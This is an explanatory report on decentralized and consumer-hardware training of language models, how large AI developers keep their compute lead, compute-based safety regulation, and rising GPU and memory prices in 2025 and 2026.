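That is nearly $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second for each of the eight H100s over 24 hours, about four times the rate assumed earlier for a gaming card. One gaming card would therefore have needed a month for the 2024 recipe and would need about two days for the 2026 one. A model of GPT-2's size needs 24 GB during training at 16 bytes per parameter, so it fits on an RTX 5090.

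The result is far from a useful model. Nanochat's documentation on Mintlify compares it to a "kindergartener" and recommends it for learning and experiments. At the speed calculated above, the 1.65-hour run takes about $1.9 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Training the 27B model from the first section, the kind people use for coding at home, takes about 170,000 times as many.

If training a model like that one also became 2.5 times cheaper every year, a run that would now take a gaming card a thousand years would take one year by about the middle of 2034. This assumes that home hardware improves as fast as rented data-centre hardware did, and that savings found on small models carry over to larger ones. Even then, people training models at home would be reproducing a model about eight years old, as they can now.

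### How machines can train together over the internet

People who do not want to wait that long propose pooling machines. The start-up Gensyn takes inspiration from volunteer projects such as SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of alien life, and Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move. Those projects could send each volunteer a separate piece of work. Training is harder to divide because every step starts from the parameters the previous step produced. When many machines share an ordinary training run, they exchange gradients at every step so that they all make the same change to the parameters.

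Machines training a model together must repeatedly exchange updates, which is quick inside a data centre but far too slow over a home connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second and a 671B-parameter model, DeepSeek V3. At that speed, one exchange would take about eight days, and the roughly 235,000 exchanges needed for training would take about 5,000 years.

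The method that made pooled training practical is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", from Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

1. Every participant starts with the same parameters $\theta^{(t)}$ and its own share of the training text.
2. Each one trains alone for $H$ steps, in the ordinary way. Participant $r$ ends up with slightly different parameters, $\theta_r^{(t,H)}$.
3. Each one subtracts its new parameters from the old ones and sends the others this accumulated change, $\Delta_r = \theta^{(t)} - \theta_r^{(t,H)}$.
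4. All of them average the changes of the $R$ participants and apply the result to the parameters they started with:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \Delta_r$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. If $\alpha$ is 1, the new model is the average of everyone's models. DiLoCo also carries over part of the previous rounds' updates, so changes that keep pointing in the same direction build up. Everyone then starts the next round from the same new model.

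The accumulated change contains one number per parameter, like the gradient from a single step, so participants who send it once every 500 steps send 500 times less data. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *DiLoCo* that eight workers trained this way did as well as workers who synchronised at every step. The method also tolerated workers dropping out and joining mid-run.

Later methods shrink the message too. SparseLoCo, which the start-up Covenant AI used for its 72B model, divides most of the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each of those takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, where the full list would use 32 bits for every change:

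$$\frac{4096 \times 32}{64 \times 14} \approx 146$$

The sender stores what it left out and adds it to the next round, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent. At 60 megabits a second, the full set of changes for a 27B model would take four hours to upload, and the compressed version would take about 100 seconds.

### What pooled runs have produced so far

The four largest projects differ widely in how much training they did. Operation counts use the usual formula, six times parameters times tokens.

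| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10B | 1 trillion | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | approved participants, up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40B | 1.2 trillion | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72B | 1.1 trillion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | anyone with at least eight B200s |
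| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos) | 100B | 1.1 billion | $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 48 A100s from several providers |

The H100, B200 and A100 are all data-centre cards. Consilience, which ran on Nous Research's Psyche network, required every participant to hold the whole model. The parameters alone take 80 GB at 16 bits, more memory than any gaming card has. So none of the four runs used consumer machines.

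Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these training runs. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants contributed, with about 17 in an average round. Each trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the cards were busy 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% in INTELLECT-1, which trained a much smaller model. The 94.5% figure assumes connections of 500 megabits a second down and 110 up, which many homes have. Few homes, however, have machines with eight B200s. Renting eight B200s costs about $50 an hour, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*, who argues that almost nobody can join on those terms, whatever the rules allow.

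Covenant-72B scores 67.1 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, scores 65.6 and was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. INTELLECT-1 scores 32.7 and Consilience 24.2, while guessing gives 25. Covenant-72B's result is good evidence that pooled training can match an ordinary cluster of similar size, but not many people would choose to use the model in 2026. Its chat version scores 40.9 on the harder MMLU-Pro, while Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model released a month later, scores 86. Qwen3.6-27B reasons at length before it answers, and the scores come from different testers, but neither difference explains a gap of 45 points.

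Orion-100B tested splitting the model itself across cards. Cruz, who leads the project at the start-up Macrocosmos, objects that DiLoCo-style runs limit the model to what the smallest participant can hold. In Orion, each card instead held a few layers, ran them and passed the intermediate results to the next card. Sixteen cards made up one copy of the model, and Orion had three copies spread over five data centres in the United States. Compression reduced each message from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB, and the cards ran about 65% as fast as they would have side by side.

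Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days because of the cost, so Orion-100B is a successful test of the training system but not a usable model. The run reached 9,000 tokens a second, and at that speed it would take nearly four years to train on as much text as Covenant-72B did. The company plans to support consumer cards last, after mixed hardware, machines that can drop out at short notice, and participants it does not know. A smaller project, Train at Home, already lets people join with their own computers, but Macrocosmos says it needs more work before it can train large models at an acceptable speed.

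The start-up Pluralis splits models between machines. This suits consumer graphics cards because no single card has to hold the whole model. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a network of volunteers.

Reinforcement learning may suit consumer machines even better, since much of the work is generating answers, which only requires running the model. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, more than 800 nodes generated answers with a 32B model, and a smaller group of machines trained the model on them. The nodes could use a copy of the model that was a few training steps out of date, so neither group had to wait for the network. Generating the answers took four times as much computing as training on them. But Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a finished model from Alibaba, so the run still depended on a large developer's release.

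Prime Intellect has since moved towards ordinary data centres. It trained INTELLECT-3 at a single site, and Palazzolo's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* counts it among the neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing. However, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a trillion-parameter model on the network that Covenant-72B used, without the team that built it.

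### What a frontier run on gaming cards would take

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took under $10^{26}$ operations to train. A hundred days have $8.64 \times 10^6$ seconds, so gaming cards that sustain $10^{14}$ operations a second could do that much in a hundred days if there were

$$\frac{10^{26}}{(8.64 \times 10^{6}) \times 10^{14}} \approx 116{,}000 \text{ of them.}$$

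That is not an absurd number of gaming cards. But it assumes that they run day and night and lose nothing by being apart.

Even if the messages were small enough for home connections, each participant's work would add less as more participants trained separately. Using data from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 participants need about six times as much compute as a single cluster. Training on the 116,000 cards in 10,000 groups of about a dozen, each holding one copy of the model, would then take 600 days, or about 700,000 cards to finish in the original time. This is a long extrapolation from eight participants, and the true loss could be much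 smaller or larger. Epoch AI is somewhat reassured by INTELLECT-1, which is about as capable as an ordinary model trained with similar compute, but that run never had more than 14 nodes.

Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical obstacle to training over the internet remains, even though the internet is 100 to 1,000 times slower than the links inside a data centre. On bandwidth, the training runs so far mostly support this. Larger models even have an advantage when participants split them by layers. Doubling a model's width doubles the data each card sends but quadruples the arithmetic, so the cards spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

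Splitting the model across cards also resolves the objection about memory. Training the 27B model takes 432 GB, so each copy needs at least fourteen RTX 5090s. But if one of the fourteen goes offline, the other thirteen sit idle until another card takes over its layers, whereas in DiLoCo, when a participant drops out, only that participant's work is lost.

Strangers may be dishonest as well as unreliable, especially when the project pays them. Covenant AI used a program that tests a sample of the submitted changes on small batches of text and checks whether the model improves. If a change helps more on random text than on the text assigned to its sender, the sender has probably copied someone else's work and loses points. The system also scales down unusually large changes so that no single participant can dominate the update. On average, about 24 participants submitted changes, and about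 17 of those submissions counted. This worked for about 70 participants with expensive servers. When Macrocosmos let anyone join a training run for a 15B-parameter model in June 2025, overload and attacks brought it down almost immediately, and the company spent the next ten months on models a tenth that size.

An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, so 116,000 of them would draw about 67 megawatts. Over a hundred days, each owner would use 1,380 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $200 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Pooling the cards spreads the load over existing electrical connections, while a large developer may struggle to get enough power to one site. But pooling does not reduce the total electricity needed. At the speeds used here, an H100 does about three times as much work per unit of electricity as an RTX 5090, so anyone paying for the power would rather use the H100.

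### How far pooled training could grow

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that pooled training at frontier scale is probably technically feasible, but it doubts that anyone can assemble enough machines. Since 2020, the largest pooled runs have grown about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years.

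To see how long such growth could last, Epoch AI looked at the largest networks built for other purposes. Folding@home peaked at $2.43 \times 10^{18}$ operations a second, or about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations in a hundred days. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could train a model with about $3 \times 10^{27}$ operations. From these, Epoch AI estimates that today's pooled networks could grow between 30 and 3,000 times. It does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

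The lower figure is the relevant one for consumer machines, because Folding@home ran on volunteers' computers, while Bitcoin miners are mostly businesses with purpose-built equipment. A volunteer network as large as Folding@home at its peak would fall short of $10^{26}$ operations by a factor of five. But it could train something like the 27B model, which takes $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, in about three months, even with the sixfold loss from training across separate machines. Covenant-72B, which was trained on data-centre cards, used about a seventh as many operations as the 27B model. Volunteers could therefore, in theory, train the kind of model people now run on gaming cards, but somebody would have to recruit them on a scale seen only once before and persuade them to leave their cards running.

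The companies that volunteers would be competing with can use the same techniques. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that developers have already trained several frontier models across more than one data centre, and estimates that start-ups working on pooled training had raised about $145 million in total. Anthropic spends more than that on computing every two days. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses the example of a single run that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, about 150 times the power of the 116,000 gaming cards.

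## The case that the largest spenders keep their lead

Anything that makes training cheaper for volunteers also makes it cheaper for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have far more to spend. Pilz and colleagues modeled this effect and concluded that capabilities can spread to more and more people while the biggest spenders keep their lead.

### Two effects of one improvement

The model joins hardware price-performance $f_h$ and algorithmic efficiency $f_a$ into a single function $f_c$:

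$$p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)$$

where, as before, $i$ is the money invested and $p$ is the model's performance. Imagine $f_c$ as a rising curve, with money along the bottom and performance up the side. Better chips or better methods shift the whole curve, and this shift has two effects. At a fixed level of performance, the price falls, so more people can afford to train such a model. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. At a fixed budget, performance rises, for rich and poor alike, which they call the performance effect.

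Cheaper hardware and smaller models both help the largest spenders as well as developers with less money. If Nvidia doubles the number of operations its gaming cards perform per dollar, it can usually build the same advance into the data-centre cards it sells to large developers. If researchers learn to fit the ability of a 27-billion-parameter model into 13.5 billion parameters, a company with a large budget can apply the method to a model a hundred times that size. Distillation is a partial exception because it copies ability from a larger model, which helps developers who are behind more than the developer that already has the best model.

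Performance here means something measurable that improves smoothly, such as loss. A capability, such as writing a program that works, can appear suddenly once performance passes some threshold. Pilz and colleagues describe how a hypothetical capability spreads. A large developer reaches it first and for a while has no competition. After more efficiency gains, a company with a moderate budget can train a model that has it, and eventually an individual can. By then the large developer has moved on to better models. They cite GPT-4 as a real example of the first stage. It was the first training run to exceed $10^{25}$ operations, and it showed abilities in mathematics and coding that no earlier model had shown.

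In the meantime, smaller companies tend to specialise. When the paper appeared, several had models that were much weaker than GPT-4 overall but beat it in finance or role-playing. Pilz and colleagues expect the variety of uses to grow most once individuals can train capable models, because individuals have a wider range of interests than companies.

### How many years a smaller budget costs

Pilz and colleagues draw their curves without numbers, so they do not say how long a capability takes to get from one actor to the next. A simple assumption gives an estimate, though the arithmetic is not theirs. Suppose performance depends only on the training budget multiplied by an efficiency that grows by a factor of $E$ every year. An actor with a thousandth of the leader's budget can match the leader's present model once efficiency has risen a thousandfold, which takes $T$ years:

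$$E^T = 1000, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln E}$$

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of hardware price-performance about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives $E = 4.2$, which corresponds to a lag of 4.8 years.

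| Follower's budget | Lag at E = 2.5 | Lag at E = 4.2 | Lag at E = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of the leader's | 2.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 1/1,000 | 7.5 years | 4.8 years | 3.0 years |
| 1/1,000,000 | 15.1 years | 9.6 years | 6.0 years |

The first column uses Karpathy's estimate of how fast the cost of matching GPT-2 fell. It is still unclear which rate applies to small budgets. At any of these rates, though, the lag grows slowly with the difference in budgets. Someone with a millionth of the leader's money is only twice as far behind as someone with a thousandth. Faster progress shortens everyone's lag, but it does not change the ratio between their training runs. At any given time, the leader can still train with a thousand times as much as someone with a thousandth of the money.

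Leaders have not kept their budgets fixed, however. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020 and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, an increase of about 2.8-fold a year. Suppose the leader triples its spending every year while the follower's stays the same. For a capability that the leader first reaches $s$ years from now,

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln E} + s \cdot \frac{\ln 3}{\ln E} \approx 4.8 + 0.77s \text{ years.}$$

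So the lag grows by about 0.77 years for every year of the leader's progress. The follower keeps improving, but needs 1.77 years to cover the ground that the leader covers in one. If the leader reaches something new five years from now, the follower reaches it 8.6 years later. The lag widens because the leader's budget grows faster than the follower's. If the follower also tripled its spending every year, the lag would hold steady at 2.7 years, but a household's computer budget does not grow that fast.

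### Secrets, released weights and ceilings

The basic version of the model assumes that budgets stay constant, everyone gets each improvement at the same time, and people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax all three assumptions. Growing budgets help the leaders, as above, and so does unequal access to improvements. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms, but its 2023 publication on GPT-4 omitted almost all of this. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own AI chips, which probably cost their own teams less than they cost outsiders. By the formula above, a secret method that makes the leader three times as efficient adds $\ln 3 / \ln 4.2$ years, or about nine months, to the lag.

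The third assumption fails in the other direction. Through the developer's own products, people can use models they could never train, and the developer stays in control. If the developer publishes the weights, everyone gets the capability at once and nobody can take it back. Theft could have a similar effect, and Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and terrorist groups as actors who might try to steal the weights of a very capable model.

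Released weights let someone who only wants to run a capable model wait months, rather than the several years faced by someone who wants to train one with their own money. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, a gap that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At $E = 4.2$, the formula would give a lag that short only if the follower had 62% of the leader's budget. It seems more likely that the developers of open models got part of their models' ability from other people's discoveries or from the outputs of stronger models, and that some of the models' benchmark scores overstate their ability.

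The four-month gap is measured against models that the public can use, and developers have better ones in-house. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's December article, gives scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Claude Fable 5.2, the best Claude model available in early December, scored 179.4. Unreleased models from September and November scored 181.8 and 186.3, so Anthropic's unreleased models were at least two months ahead of its public ones.

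The leaders may also lose their advantage when a task reaches what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, where there is nothing left to gain. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget adds almost nothing and smaller actors can catch up. Some ceilings are practical rather than technical. A device that responds to a fixed list of voice commands does not become more useful when its model learns rare words. Steeply diminishing returns would have much the same effect as a ceiling, and Thompson's *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues that language models are heading towards them.

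Even then the leader may keep its customers. It may have built the model into products people already use, as Google did when it put its chatbot Bard into its search engine and office software, or used its early profits to grow until nobody else could match its costs. Pilz and colleagues call these winner-takes-all effects. They also point out that in some fields only relative performance counts. A trading firm that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit, and a law firm only needs a better argument than the other side's. A small lead in ability can be worth a great deal in those fields, but it may add nothing to a content filter that already catches most of what it should.

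### What the largest developers spend

Actual spending has grown at least as fast as the threefold rate in the example. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold (You). Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If Anthropic's training budget grew as fast as its total spending, someone with a constant budget would fall almost a year further behind every year.

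Customers pay for much of this. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Compute took 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). The best models bring in the money that pays for the next ones, which is close to the winner-takes-all mechanism that Pilz and colleagues described. A university or a network of volunteers has no comparable income.

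But the total is a poor guide to the cost of any one model. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Using press reports, Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. In one week of July, about 6% of the research compute went to safety work and about 12% to research done by AI itself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of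 AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

This heavy spending on experiments helps explain why the same few companies keep reaching new capabilities first. Most tests of researchers' ideas need compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* distinguishes two kinds of need. Some innovations take a very large number of operations to develop, for instance because researchers have to train large models to see whether an idea works. Others take few operations but need a lot of hardware at the same time. Someone with one machine cannot do either kind of experiment.

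Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to put numbers on this:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

METR estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute, and that counting this extra compute separately brings AI's share below 50%. The exponents in the model are assumed rather than measured, but they imply that a team with as many researchers as Anthropic and a thousandth of its research compute would make progress about 22 times more slowly.

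Followers can skip most of these experiments, though. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what worked at the frontier can replicate the result for a fraction of the original cost. Based on the 2024 figures for OpenAI, that fraction is about a tenth. A follower who knew exactly what to do could spend its entire research budget on the final run, which would have the same effect as a tenfold larger budget and cut the lag by 1.6 years. Nobody outside a frontier company knows that much, so the real saving is smaller.

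### Frontier models under 10^26 operations

Some Claude models that advanced the frontier took under $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to Kaplan. In the same December 2026 article, he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, but that compute remained perhaps the most important resource for AI research. These statements have rather different implications for whether the largest spenders keep their lead.

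The number of operations favours diffusion. Karpathy's server costs $3 an hour per H100, and his 2024 run got about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second out of each. At that speed and price,

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \times \$3 \approx \$210 \text{ million.}$$

Anthropic spends $210 million on compute in two days. The largest training run in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, so Anthropic advanced the frontier a year later with less than a fifth of that compute. A medium-sized government or a large company outside the AI industry could also pay $210 million. A hobbyist with one gaming card would need about 32,000 years for a run of Anthropic's size, though at $E = 4.2$, in about seven years one card could match the result with a year's work.

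The word "most" also allows exceptions. In a reply to backslashN's forum post, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement is consistent with the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations and that methods developed since then could reproduce it with about a third of that. If so, it is a good example of the access effect, because the computation needed to reproduce a particular frontier model would have fallen to about a third within a year, but the methods belong to the company that was already ahead.

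This is also why the statement about algorithmic progress does not clearly favour either side. Once a method is known, it costs nothing to copy, while a data centre costs the second buyer as much as the first, so a lead based on methods should be easier to lose than one based on hardware. But frontier companies now publish very little about how they train their models. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that a developer which put no limits on its internal research could stay at the frontier without any single run above $10^{26}$ operations. In that case, Anthropic stays ahead because it has knowledge that others lack, and its lead will last as long as it finds new methods faster than the old ones leak.

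The last part of the statement most strongly supports the case for the largest spenders. Anthropic needs huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, whatever the size of the run that produces the released model. An outsider with $210 million can buy an equally large run, but not the experiments from which Anthropic learned how to use it. So the advantage of a big budget seems to come more from the earlier research than from the final run. That advantage helps a company reach a capability first, but does much less to stop others from reaching it later.

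### Overseeing the leaders and preparing for everyone else

If large developers discover new capabilities first, they will usually discover the dangerous ones first too, such as helping design bioweapons or evading human control. Pilz and colleagues therefore recommend that governments begin with these developers. Governments could require developers to test large models for such capabilities and assess the risks, and could monitor the largest computing clusters. Cloud companies could check who their customers are and shut down harmful uses quickly.

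Monitoring is easier because a few companies own most of the relevant hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But watching the leading developers would not be enough. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute then, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Some dangerous models would also escape this monitoring because they need little compute to train. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about $10^{20}$ operations to train, which a gaming card could do in twelve days. Pilz and colleagues worry that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

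Oversight of large developers works only for a time, because the access effect eventually brings the same capabilities to people nobody is watching. Society can use that time to prepare. Developers could tell governments what they have found, and governments could restrict other things an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Large developers could also use their better models for defence, such as finding and fixing security holes before weaker models can exploit them. In cybersecurity they would have about half a year to do this, because Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in October 2026.

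In biology, a better model may not help the defender much, since designing a toxic agent could be easier than finding a cure for it. For capabilities like that, Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers share the parameters only with responsible researchers and that governments consider moratoria on particular areas of research. They also discuss a joint pause by all the leading developers, and note that it becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts. If efficiency kept growing 4.2-fold a year, then after two years anyone with an eighteenth of the leaders' budget could train a model at the limit the leaders had agreed on.

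Kaplan's figures create a more immediate problem for this kind of oversight. According to 机器之心, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use $10^{26}$ training operations to define the frontier models subject to safety obligations, which would leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026. Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of $10^{25}$ since June. At the prices used above, a run of that size costs about $21 million, so the rule would cover many more developers. Even that threshold would not stay adequate for long if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, because what takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take $10^{25}$ in about two years.

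backslashN sees the disclosure as really bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough, or may be enough already. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities turn out to need, and expects the next generation of models to need far more than $10^{26}$ operations.

Some newer proposals look at a company's whole compute budget instead of single runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how developers allocate their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) work out how to check such figures. Each company would log every job, sort the jobs into categories such as capabilities research and serving customers, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for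 an outside auditor to verify. A company could cheat by running experiments on somebody else's hardware or by mislabelling capabilities research, but Dean and Larsen think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If the leaders' advantage comes mainly from experiments, compute allocation is the right thing to measure, but the scheme covers only companies big enough to audit. It would not catch someone who rents $21 million worth of cards and repeats what the leaders did two years earlier.

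## Is consumer hardware getting cheaper?

The lag estimates in the previous section are based on the assumption that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before. That rate describes the past two decades fairly well, but only for arithmetic speed, and a home machine usually runs out of memory first. Retail prices have also stopped following this trend since 2025. In September 2026, the RTX 5090, the gaming card used as the example so far, sold for two and a half times its launch price.

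### The long-run trend

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated that the peak number of operations per second a dollar buys in a graphics card had doubled every 2.46 years. They fitted an exponential trend to 470 cards that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the cards that researchers used most for machine learning and 2.95 years for the best-value card of each month. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspect that the machine-learning figure partly reflects laboratories choosing better cards over time. They consider two years too short a doubling time and settle on about two and a half.

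Epoch AI has a newer estimate, but it covers the chips that data centres buy. Between 2023 and 2025, the performance bought by the average dollar rose 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (the plausible range is 1.4 to 2.3). Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Because most of the gain came from that one switch, 1.7 years is a shaky basis for a forecast. Gaming cards may also not have improved at the same rate.

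### Arithmetic, memory size and memory speed

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, looked separately at the parts that matter for AI in Nvidia's data-centre cards from the mid-2000s to 2025. The doubling times below follow from their growth rates.

| What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
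| Memory size | 9.0% | 8.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.8% | 9.2 years |

Bandwidth is the amount of data a card can read from its memory per second. Gaming cards use GDDR, a cheaper type of memory than the best data-centre cards use. Among data-centre cards with GDDR, memory size per dollar grew 11.4% a year, but bandwidth per dollar grew only 4.6% a year, doubling every 15 years.

These differences matter because running a model and training one put different demands on a card. For each token the 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B generates, an RTX 5090 takes about 9.4 milliseconds to read parameters and half a millisecond to do the arithmetic. Ten times the arithmetic speed would therefore barely speed up responses to a single user, but twice the memory bandwidth would make them almost twice as fast.

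Comparing Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips comes close to a controlled test of this. The H200 has the same processor but more and faster memory, and it produces up to 1.9 times as much text with a 70B model, according to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. That is a best-case figure from an investment firm, but the direction matches the calculation. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) finds the same problem across the industry. For two decades, the peak arithmetic speed of servers has tripled every two years while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold every two years, so memory has become the main bottleneck, particularly for running models.

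Training makes much better use of the arithmetic units, because a card can process thousands of tokens together and use each parameter it reads for all of them. Arithmetic speed therefore determines how long the job takes, provided it fits in memory. When a model has to be split over several cards, the speed of the links between them also matters. An H100 can exchange 900 GB a second with its neighbours, seven times the rate of the standard PCI Express connection that gaming cards rely on, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023).

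Arithmetic speed, which limits training, has improved faster than anything else on a card. But training a 27B model at home still requires a thousand times more arithmetic. Running a better model may require only two or four times more memory, though memory has improved so slowly that even this would take years.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

The best data-centre chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. The companies that make it also make the ordinary memory in laptops and gaming cards, and factory space used for one can't be used for the other. Gavois (2026), in *Le DGX Spark descend à 64 Go*, attributes the memory shortage very largely to Nvidia's growing need for high-bandwidth memory. Demand shows little sign of slowing, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about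 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. That August it still cost under $2,500, according to Epoch AI. By September 1, 2026, the usual price was about $5,000 (TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090*). That was 41% more than in February, which implies a February price of around $3,500. The card then disappeared from American online shops, and resellers asked up to $9,500 for it (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*). It has since returned at three times the list price or more (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*).

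Desktop AI boxes offer more memory for the money, but they have also become more expensive. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with 128 GB of memory, launched at $3,999 and later had a list price of $4,699. Nvidia raised that to $6,995 on October 2, 2026, according to Funk's *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (2026). A version with half the memory now costs $4,999, more than the full machine cost in September. Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) gives prices for other 128 GB machines, taken from the makers' own American stores.

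| Machine | Memory | Price | Date in 2026 | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (card only) | 32 GB | about $5,000 | September 1 | $156 |
| Dell box with the DGX Spark's chip | 64 GB | $4,999 | October 2 | $78 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | $6,995 | October 2 | $55 |
| Microsoft Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | 128 GB | $5,999.99 | November 28 | $47 |
| GMKtec EVO-X2 (AMD chip) | 128 GB | $3,499.99 | November 28 | $27 |

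The desktops are less of a bargain than the last column suggests, because their memory is much slower. The DGX Spark reads about 273 GB a second, less than a sixth of the RTX 5090's rate, so it can generate at most 16 tokens a second with the 17 GB file, compared with 105 on the card. These machines suit mixture-of-experts models, which need a lot of memory but read only a small part of it for each token.

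Prices of cheaper graphics cards have risen too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) tracks the lowest in-stock price of each model in ten countries and found in early November that graphics cards cost 35% more than three months before. The RTX 5050, Nvidia's entry-level card, was on average 41% above its list price, and in the United States it went from $310 to $420 in a month. These increases are large but far smaller than the RTX 5090's 150%, so that card overstates how much gaming hardware in general has risen in price.

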